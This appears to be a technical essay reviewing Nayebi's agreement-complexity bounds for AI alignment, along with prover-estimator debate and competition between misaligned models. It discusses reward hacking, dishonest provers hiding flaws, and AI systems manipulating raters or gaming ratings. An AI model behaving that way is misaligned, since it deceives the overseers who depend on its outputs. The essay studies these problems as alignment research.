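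The agents would agree under a stronger assumption. If their partitions are connected and tight at the start, a common prior fits their opinions before anyone speaks, and they can skip the first stage. We could also assume that their pooled information identifies the true state and that they announce their observations instead of just their expectations. They would then all know the state, and their priors would no longer matter. Or we could assume that they are willing to give up their priors for a compromise, such as 0.5 in the first example. But this assumes that they agree, and Bayesian updating gives them no reason to compromise.

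Agents who can announce their observations need far fewer messages than the theorem's bound. A partition has at most D cells, so an agent can identify her cell in about log₂ D bits, and all N agents can do so in about N log₂ D bits per task. If a state consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, each agent sends at most 10,000 bits per task, while the N²D term in Nayebi's bound exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages. So when agents can agree by pooling their information, agreement does not require the factor D, which comes from Nayebi's protocol.

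### What every protocol needs

Nayebi's general lower bound is meant to apply to every possible protocol. According to this result, there are functions, states and priors for which the agents must exchange at least

Ω(MN² log(1/ε))

bits. For one task and two agents, this is Aaronson's Ω(log(1/ε)).

The conference paper leaves the proof to an extended version. The July 2025 revision of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a proof in which each agent has a private input and f is a scaled sum of all the inputs. The proof multiplies a lower bound for one pair of agents by the number of pairs, which is where N² comes from.

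This multiplication is invalid because a single message can help many pairs agree. Suppose each agent has a number between 0 and 1, and they want to estimate the sum. Each agent rounds her number to the nearest multiple of ε/N and sends it to a coordinator, who adds up the numbers and sends everyone the total. The rounding errors add up to at most ε/2, so all the agents' estimates are within ε of each other.

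With 1,000 agents and ε at 0.01, each agent sends 17 bits and receives 27. The total is about 44,000 bits, whereas N² log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6 million. The constants in the lower bound could account for part of this difference. But the coordinator's method uses on the order of N log(N/ε) bits, which grows more slowly with N than N² log(1/ε), so for large enough groups it uses far fewer bits whatever the constants are.

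The sum can also exceed 1, while the framework requires f to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the sum by N would fix this but make the task much easier. If the inputs are independent and the agents share a prior, each agent's own number would then change her estimate by at most 1/N. A thousand agents would therefore start within 0.001 of each other and would not need to talk.

A weaker bound still holds for the original sum. Aaronson's counting argument, applied with one agent as one party and all the others as the second, shows that each agent must send on the order of log(1/ε) bits. The group must therefore send on the order of N log(1/ε) bits, which is close to what the coordinator's method uses.

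Some other quantity could in principle require more communication than a sum. But for agents with a common prior, the conference paper quotes Aaronson's bound of Nd²/(δε)² messages. If the agents talk through a hub, d is 2, and for fixed ε and δ the bound grows only in proportion to N. If the agents have different priors, the lower bound can be trivially true, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.1, where no number of bits is enough.

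The factor M is easier to justify, because agents who have separate private information about each task must discuss each task separately. But if all the objectives depend on the same state, agents with a common prior can settle them all by pooling their information once.

Linear growth in M is also mild. For two agents, a million objectives and ε = 0.01, MN² log₂(1/ε) is about 27 million bits, or three megabytes. Nayebi calls alignment with "all human values" intractable because M might itself be exponentially large, for instance if every state had its own objective.

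Nayebi also posted the paper to an online archive, the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, in November 2025. As of April 2026, its entry there listed no revisions or comments. He presented the algorithm and the lower bounds again in a June 2026 talk and did not mention a correction to either.

### Lower bounds for restricted protocols

Nayebi gives two further lower bounds, each for a narrower class of protocols.

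The first class consists of smooth protocols, which must not leave the agents' beliefs much further apart than they were at the start. More precisely, when the agents reach agreement, the total variation distance between their posteriors (half the sum of the absolute differences) must be at most cν, where c is less than 1/2 − δ/ν. For these protocols, the bound is

Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))).

This hardly differs from the general bound. Nayebi assumes that ν is at most 1, and log₂(1/ε) is at least 1 when ε is at most 1/2. Adding ν therefore at most doubles the bound, and a factor of two makes no difference in Ω notation.

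The second class consists of bounded-Bayes-factor, or BBF, protocols. In these, a b-bit message can be at most βᵇ times as likely in one state as in another, for some fixed β above 1. If β is 3 and Bob considers one state a thousand times as likely as another, Alice needs at least seven bits to persuade him that they are equally likely, since 3⁶ is only 729. Nayebi considers this realistic because people usually change their minds gradually. For BBF protocols that reach agreement through the canonical equalities, starting from connected and tight partitions, he gives a bound of

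Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))).

The table compares the bounds, without their constants, for five tasks, ten agents and 1,000 states per task, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5.

| Bound | Applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MN² log₂(1/ε) | lower bound for every protocol (proof in doubt) | 3,300 bits |
| MN²(ν + log₂(1/ε)) | lower bound for smooth protocols | 3,600 bits |
| MN²(Dν + log₂(1/ε)) | lower bound for BBF protocols using the canonical equalities | 253,000 bits |
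| MN²D | upper bound for the algorithm's first stage, if it ends | 500,000 messages |
| M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) | upper bound for its second stage | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ messages |

Nayebi concludes that his upper bound is tight for the BBF class apart from an additive polynomial term. In this example, that term is 2.5 billion times as large as the rest of the bound. With the lower exponents that Aaronson's result allows, it would still be about 500,000 times as large.

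The factor D in the BBF bound comes from the restrictions on the protocol. When partitions are connected and tight, no two states can share a cell in more than one agent's partition, so the agents' pooled observations always identify the true state. In the example, each agent could announce her cell in ten bits, and everybody would know the state of every task after 500 bits in total. BBF protocols do not allow such announcements, because each one rules out states completely. But ordinary evidence often rules out states too. When Alice tells Bob that she has inspected the roof tiles and found them undamaged, he can discard all the states in which they are damaged.

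The same restriction makes it hard to compare the BBF bound with the two-stage algorithm. The algorithm's first stage makes progress by ruling out states, but every BBF message has some chance of occurring in every state, so no message rules out a state. Nayebi reports that his two-bit messages can satisfy the BBF condition with a small overhead. This might work for the second stage, where Aaronson's agents also use noisy messages, but noise would prevent the splits that the first stage relies on.

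The agents also do not need to create a common prior under these conditions. As the three-state example showed, a common prior already fits their opinions if their partitions are connected and tight. Agents who know each other's priors could calculate it without communicating. They could then use Aaronson's protocol directly, where the number of messages does not depend on D, provided that they measure the probability of agreement by this common prior.

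### Agents with limited computing power

Nayebi also extends Aaronson's sampling trees to many tasks and to agents without a common prior. His bounded agents can evaluate f in any given state and draw random states from any agent's prior. Each operation can take longer for people than for AI systems, so the theorem uses separate times for the q humans and the N − q AI agents. T is the sum, over all agents, of the time each needs to draw one sample and evaluate one state.

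As in Aaronson's smoothed protocol, the agents hide small errors by adding noise that tapers off linearly (triangular noise). Its width is at most 2α, where α is between ε/50 and ε/40. Each node of the sampling tree has B branches, and B must be at least 1/α. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the failure probabilities of the two stages, the agents need time of order

MT × (B^(N²D ln(3MN²D/δ₁)/ln(1/α)) + B^(9M²N⁷/(δ₂ε)²)).

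(The printed formula inverts the fraction 3MN²D/δ₁, which would make the first exponent negative.) The first term is exponential in the number of states, which may itself be exponential in the length of a task's description.

The problem with the first stage also affects this theorem, since bounded agents with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and no private information will not agree either. Even where the first stage works, the formula enormously overstates how hard it is to reach agreement. For two agents and one task with ten states, with α at 1/100, B at its minimum of 100 and δ₁ at 0.25, the first term is about 10¹⁰⁷. Yet an agent could estimate all ten of another agent's probabilities to within about one percentage point from 10,000 samples, and then do the remaining sums exactly. These estimates would not capture the relative sizes of very small probabilities, but they would be accurate enough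 for most purposes.

The number of branches depends on how closely the agents must imitate perfect Bayesians. Nayebi defines total Bayesian wannabes as agents who pass a version of Aaronson's referee test on every task. Because the agents have no common prior, the test measures the referee's advantage under each agent's prior. The sum of these advantages must be at most ρ.

For total Bayesian wannabes, the second term becomes

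(11/α)^(729M⁶N²¹/(δ₂ε)⁶) × (1/ρ)^(18M²N⁷/(δ₂ε)²).

Nayebi gives an example with two agents who share a prior and have a single task, with ε, δ and ρ all at 1/2. These are very loose requirements, but the formula gives about 10 to the power 10^13.28 subroutine calls. This number has about 19 trillion digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Most of this figure comes from a loose bound on the number of messages. The exponent in the first factor is the cube of the largest number of messages the agents might need. Nayebi's general formula bounds that number by 9N⁷/(δε)², which is 18,432 in the example. Aaronson's smoothed protocol covers the same case and needs at most 2/(δε²) messages, or 16. Replacing 18,432 with 16 reduces the number of calls from one with 19 trillion digits to one with about 12,500. That is still far too many for any computer, but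 the size of the reduction shows that the larger figure is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach agreement. Both figures are upper bounds for particular versions of one method, so neither shows that bounded agents must do this much work.

### Finding a needle in a haystack

Nayebi proves a lower bound for bounded agents, but only for sampling-tree protocols. For any such protocol, there are a task and a pair of agents with prior distance at least ν for which the protocol must draw Ω(1/ν) samples before any agent sends a message.

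Two priors might differ only in the probability of one very rare state, the needle. If that probability is about ν, an agent who samples states at random will typically need about 1/ν samples to find the needle. Nayebi chooses ν of order e⁻ᴰ, so the number of samples is exponential in D. This is about 485 million samples for a task with 20 states and about 10⁴³ for one with 100.

The difficulty comes from the needle's rarity and depends little on the number of states. With only two states, a needle with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would be just as hard to find. If all 100 states were equally likely, a few hundred samples would usually include nearly all of them.

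An agent who knows about the needle could also describe it to the others directly, which takes seven bits when there are 100 states. The lower bound does not apply to protocols that allow this, because it is a bound on sampling-tree protocols, in which agents must learn each other's beliefs by drawing random states.

Agents who only want approximate agreement may not need to find the needle. If their priors differ by ν and they see the same evidence, the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most ν/ε, measured by either agent's prior. With 20 states and ε = 0.1, this bound is about one in 50 million. The agents could therefore treat their priors as identical and still agree far more reliably than any practical value of δ requires.

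Because f is at most 1, a state with a probability of one in 485 million can hardly affect its average, even if that state is a catastrophe. Agents who care about such states would have to choose an objective that gives those states more weight. The blog post *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* points out that the framework can represent objectives based on extreme events. If an objective depends only on the rare states, two priors that are almost identical overall can lead to completely different estimates, so the agents would have to examine those states specifically.

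## What the results imply for aligning AI systems with people

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to people's values. Nayebi treats it as a problem of agreement, in which people and AI systems exchange judgments until they give similar scores to the same behavior. His practical advice is mostly sensible, but his theorems support it less than he suggests, partly because agents can agree without being aligned. Two other research groups use some of the same mathematics to study AI systems that may be dishonest or have the wrong goals.

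### Treating alignment as agreement

Many companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments. Further training then pushes the first model toward replies that the reward model scores highly. Nayebi matches the parts of this process to the parts of his framework.

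| In the framework | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Objective | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal or privacy, each with its own reward function |
| Agent | A human rater or an AI system |
| State | A prompt, what the model did in response, and a record of the tools it used |
| Message | A preference between two replies, a rating on a scale or a safety flag |
| Agreement | Reward models that are consistent and ratings that converge |

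Nayebi regards this as a best case, because the agents are rational and honest and every message arrives. He argues that if alignment is hard even then, limited computing power, noise and deception can only make it harder. But agreement isn't always harder for less rational agents. Aaronson noted that agents who ignore their evidence and always say 1/2 agree before sending any messages. A lower bound for ideal Bayesians therefore doesn't necessarily apply to less rational agents.

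### Few objectives and critical cases

Nayebi first recommends choosing a small number of objectives. His lower bound grows with that number, so he considers it intractable to encode "all human values", though in a June 2026 comment on Aaronson's blog he wrote more cautiously that this "can be" intractable. His blog post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, gives the example of a coding assistant, which has to write complete, working code but doesn't have to solve morality. In the same post, he treats the number of agents as a smaller problem, since people often don't care whether AI systems agree with each other as long as they agree with people.

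The bound is a weak argument for this advice, since it came to only about three megabytes for two agents and a million objectives. The number of objectives is also a poor measure of how complicated people's values are. Developers could combine a million values into one score for a reply's overall quality, which the framework would count as a single objective. The score's complexity would add nothing to the bound, because every agent knows the score function from the start. In practice, most of the work would be deciding how to weigh the values against each other.

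His second conclusion is that reward hacking is unavoidable when there are many possible states. Reward hacking means earning high scores in ways the designers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the program. Nayebi argues that bounded agents cannot sample every rare state, so they will leave some failures uncorrected. According to the blog post, the lower bounds also apply to all bounded functions, so no reward function is unhackable in practice. But the theorems prove only that some functions and priors are hard. For example, agents need no messages to agree on a function that gives every state the same score. The sampling theorem counts samples and does not include an agent that tries to maximize its reward.

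A better reason to worry about rare states is that training can make them common. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a top score to a reply that would turn up once in 485 million random samples. The mistake hardly affects the average score at first, but a system trained to maximize its score might find that reply and give it every time.

This supports Nayebi's third recommendation, to concentrate oversight on the cases that matter most for safety. He suggests looking for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random, testing over several steps of interaction, and setting a separate error limit for each group of critical cases. But somebody has to identify those groups, and a system may fail in a way that nobody thought to look for.

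### Corrigibility as a small set of values

Nayebi's main candidate for a small set of values is corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. He divides it into five goals, in strict order of priority:

1. Defer to people by waiting for their approval.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact beyond the task.
5. Do the task well.

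A gain on an earlier goal outweighs any loss on a later one. If a developer added the five scores together without restrictions, a large enough reward for the task could make up for disabling the off-switch. The post reports a proof that an agent with the right priorities is corrigible over many steps, in a model where a person can switch it off. Errors in learning and planning raise the probability of failure only linearly. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can check whether an arbitrary, possibly hacked agent will stay safe forever, although checking a fixed number of steps is feasible.

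A commenter on the post objected that an agent with strict priorities would in practice consider only the first one. Two actions almost never have exactly the same expected score on the first goal, so the later goals would almost never break a tie. For example, the agent would always choose an action with a one-in-a-million chance of violating the first goal over one with a two-in-a-million chance, however useless the safer action was. Nayebi replied that his safety goals do not depend on long-range predictions. The agent satisfies the first goal by waiting for approval, and the fourth compares one step with doing nothing. The commenter accepted that this works in the formal model but thought it would be hard to build a real AI system that was short-sighted in the right way.

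Another reader wanted "don't kill all the humans" on the list. Nayebi said the rule fits under the fourth goal, because killing everyone would rule out many later corrections. The reader thought this put it too far down. Nayebi replied that the fourth goal effectively works as a hard constraint, and that people could also include the rule in the second goal. If the goals are strictly ordered, leaving the rule under the fourth is safe only if no action that kills everyone scores even slightly better on the first three.

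A third objection to the bound itself was that, even if human values are complicated, a model might deduce nearly all of them from its training text before any human feedback. People would then only have to point to the right part of what the model already knows. Nayebi replied that the model still has to get the bits from somewhere, whether in this early training or later. The commenter agreed but added that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. The commenter's point seems right. With that many bits and ε at 0.01, Nayebi's formula would not rule out two agents agreeing on 30 trillion objectives, although only some of the text is about values.

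Corrigibility could still be a good target, since people who disagree about ethics might all want a working off-switch. But a list of five goals is not necessarily simple. For instance, an agent can't decide whether an action has a low impact without some idea of which effects people care about.

### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement theorems are about beliefs, but alignment also depends on what a system does. An AI system could predict exactly how people would rate the honesty of each possible reply and then choose a dishonest one. Nayebi's definition also doesn't specify who must change their mind. If an AI system persuaded everybody to adopt its estimates, the group would satisfy the definition just as well as if the system had learned theirs. Even if all the agents were honest, they could end up agreeing on something false.

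The theorems assume that agents report what they believe. A system trained to get high ratings has an incentive to send whatever messages raise them, and people may not understand its strategy well enough to correct for it. This problem would arise even if human values were simple.

The next assumption is that there is a well-defined quantity to estimate, such as whether a program works or a drug cures a disease. But two people might know every relevant fact about a reply and still disagree about whether it should have revealed less private information. Hearing each other's scores would give them no new evidence, so they would have no reason to update. Developers could make the objective well defined by using the average score that a particular group of people would give. Choosing the group and the method of averaging would still require value judgments, and the theorem doesn't determine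 either choice.

Conversation calibration requires someone to observe the outcome after each case, though it doesn't require a shared prior. Values have no obvious outcome to observe, as a rain forecast does. People's ratings could serve as outcomes, but a model that learned to make calibrated predictions of them would also be predicting the raters' mistakes. If raters approve of a certain kind of flattering falsehood 70% of the time, a model that predicts 70% approval for replies containing it is perfectly calibrated even though those replies are false.

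### Debate with a limited judge

One way to deal with dishonesty is to give another AI system a reason to expose it. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue about a question that is too hard for a person to judge. In the recursive version, one system breaks its answer into simpler claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until they reach a claim the person can check. The person never has to form an opinion about the whole answer, so lower bounds on agreement do not directly apply.

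*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of this method, which is that a dishonest system can hide a flaw where neither system can find it. Suppose the dishonest system claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The system divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both systems know that one of the ten claims is false. They can't find out which one without factoring the number, and no known method is fast enough. The honest system can only challenge a claim at random and will usually pick a true one.

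In the new protocol, the first system, called the prover, still breaks up the problem. The second, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for the claims, not find the flaw. If it can tell that one claim must be false but not where the factor is, it can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and the prover's overall answer a 0% chance.

The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. It gains or loses in proportion to the estimate's error. If the prover picks one of the ten claims at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. In the full protocol, the estimator must also keep its probabilities consistent from one round to the next, and a person's judgment decides the last round.

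The proof relies on outcome indistinguishability, the standard Dwork and colleagues developed for forecasters. For any prover, some estimator can produce probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth on average. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the amount it needs does not depend on how hard the individual claims are.

### Arguments that survive small errors

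An honest prover must also be able to win, which would be impossible if the estimator could defeat every argument by doubting each claim a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε probability of changing, for some modest number ρ.

Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favorable studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be correct, ρ is 1,000. Mathematical proofs often have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them by computer and using debate for less exact claims. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct.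 This can make the system less useful, but the guarantee against dishonest provers does not depend on stability.

Stability also determines how often training gives useful feedback. In the older kind of debate, with ten claims per round and five rounds, challenging claims at random finds a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ at 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates to give a useful signal.

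In this example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound on the estimator's computation is far larger than the prover's computation, although they describe the two as comparable. For a guarantee of correct answers 95% of the time, the bound is more than 10²² steps for each bit of the question, ignoring constants, and the estimator can consult the prover at each step. The guarantee also requires the problem to satisfy the theorem's conditions on all but about two questions in a million. The estimator's size grows exponentially with the number of claims per round because it must assign a probability to every combination of true and false claims.

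The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but it does not provide a practical way to build one. It repeatedly corrects the estimator's probabilities by comparing them with the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to find. Developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator.

An earlier version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the overall probability that each claim is wrong. The theorem still treats the human judge's final answer as correct. A limited judge is enough because the last claim is simple. However, a judge with a systematic bias could reward the wrong side, and the paper leaves that problem open.

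### Competition between misaligned systems

In debate, each system only wants to win. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead consider AI systems that want to influence what a person does. They note that agreement protocols assume agents express their true beliefs, and ask whether competition between the systems could make up for a lack of honesty.

Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are five companies, and each model values the patient's benefit but adds 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own sponsor's drug. None of the models has the doctor's goals, but the average of their goals is the patient's benefit plus 0.04 for each of the five drugs. Adding the same amount to every option does not change which is best, so ranking the drugs by the average gives exactly the doctor's ranking.

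The general condition, which Collina and colleagues call approximate market alignment, is that some weighted average of the systems' goals, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's goals for every action and every state of the world. The systems all have the same information, and each commits in advance to a way of conversing. The user knows how each system will behave and talks to all of them.

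If a perfectly aligned system could tell the user her best action, then in every Nash equilibrium she loses at most 2ε by talking to the misaligned ones instead. Suppose the user is a doctor, and one company's model started telling her everything she needs to know. She would then choose the best treatment, whichever model had informed her. No model can gain from such a change in equilibrium, so each model's utility must be at least as high in equilibrium as it would be if the doctor were fully informed. The same is true of the weighted average of the models' utilities, which matches the doctor's own utility to within ε, so she loses at most 2ε.

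Competition cannot correct a bias that all the systems share. If every company's model added 0.2 for prescribing any drug over no drug, so would every weighted average of the models. Even with the best choice of constant, ε would be 0.1, and the doctor could lose up to 0.2, the size of the bias.

Collina and colleagues also suggest that the condition could arise by chance, if developers all aim for the user's goals but err in different ways. With ten actions, ten states and ε at 0.1, their formula requires 415 independent systems for a 95% chance of success. Real systems often learn from similar data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

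### Users who are not perfectly rational

The first theorem requires the user to learn exactly which action is best. Collina and colleagues relax this requirement for a user who reports her honest estimates and chooses by quantal response, a model of limited rationality from economics. She is most likely to choose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes chooses another, and the probability of each choice depends smoothly on her estimates.

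Suppose the user rates two treatments at 0.500 and 0.501. If she were perfectly rational, she would always choose the second, and an error of 0.002 could reverse her choice. A quantal response user, with a typical setting of the formula, chooses the second 50.25% of the time, and the same error would hardly change that probability. This stability helps the proof because two systems that give her nearly the same estimates then affect her choices in nearly the same way. Aaronson added noise to his agents' messages for a similar reason. In this example, choosing this way lowers her expected utility by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

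The theorem also requires the user's evidence and the systems' evidence to be substitutes, so that agreement implies accuracy. Its guarantee is very weak. Even with two possible actions and no alignment error, the formula guarantees that the user loses at most a quarter of the scale only after more than 10²³ rounds of conversation.

The proof also has a gap. Frongillo and colleagues showed that agreement makes estimates accurate on average, but the proof applies their result as if it held every time two estimates matched. In the earlier example with two tests, Alice and Bob could both start at 80%, even though their pooled evidence implied 94%. The argument can probably be repaired, since a small average error means large errors are rare, but the numbers would change.

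A third version needs no assumption about evidence. The user tests each system, then talks only to the one that serves her best. She again loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned system. If she were losing more, at least one system would do better by its own objective under full alignment, and it could get that outcome by offering to behave as a fully aligned system would, because she would then choose it.

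These results replace the assumption of honesty with other strong assumptions. The AI systems must reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, and in the first and third versions the user must respond perfectly to the systems' behavior. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally implausible. They also model a single set of goals, so the theorems do not settle what AI systems should do when users want different things.

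### Experiments with language models

Prover-estimator debate depends on useful probability estimates, and language models do not always provide them. In Shi and colleagues' maze experiments, models' stated probabilities hardly helped until a small trained network corrected them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting estimates by sampling several answers from a model or by using the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, but they do not report experiments with either method. They also recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong opponent.

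Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of models can match a person's judgments better than any one model. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios as "an everyday person with common sense", and these scores stood in for a human user's. GPT-4.1 rewrote the instructions in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again with each version. The second experiment used real people's average movie ratings and 100 versions of instructions to rate movies like an average viewer.

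For both tasks, the researchers fitted a weighted combination of the 100 versions to the target scores and tested it on examples they had not used for fitting.

| Task | Source of the target scores | Reduction in mean squared error compared with the best single version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4.1-mini | about 52% |
| Movies | Human ratings | about 75% |

These reductions correspond to typical errors about 31% and 50% smaller. A simple average did much worse, and for movies it was less accurate than the best single version. The versions evidently made many of the same mistakes, which is evidence against assuming that their errors are independent and will cancel out. To find better weights, the researchers needed the target scores, which a user might not have for the decisions she cares about.

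A third experiment used answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys, with nine language models and 50 randomly chosen people for each of four surveys. The best weighted combination of models was again closer to people's answers than the best single model, and adding models generally improved the fit.

All three experiments measured average error, but the theorem requires a small error for every action and state. A combination could therefore fit 999 moral scenarios well and fail badly on the most important one. The experiments also compared the scores and opinions that models output, which may differ from the goals that guide their behavior or their developers' decisions.

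Collina and colleagues calculated what would happen when a user picks the best of several competing systems. Their examples had about three to five states, three to nine actions and up to six systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases she did considerably better with two systems than with one. A program found the equilibria from tables of the systems' goals, without using any language models, so the results do not show whether real AI systems would compete in this way.
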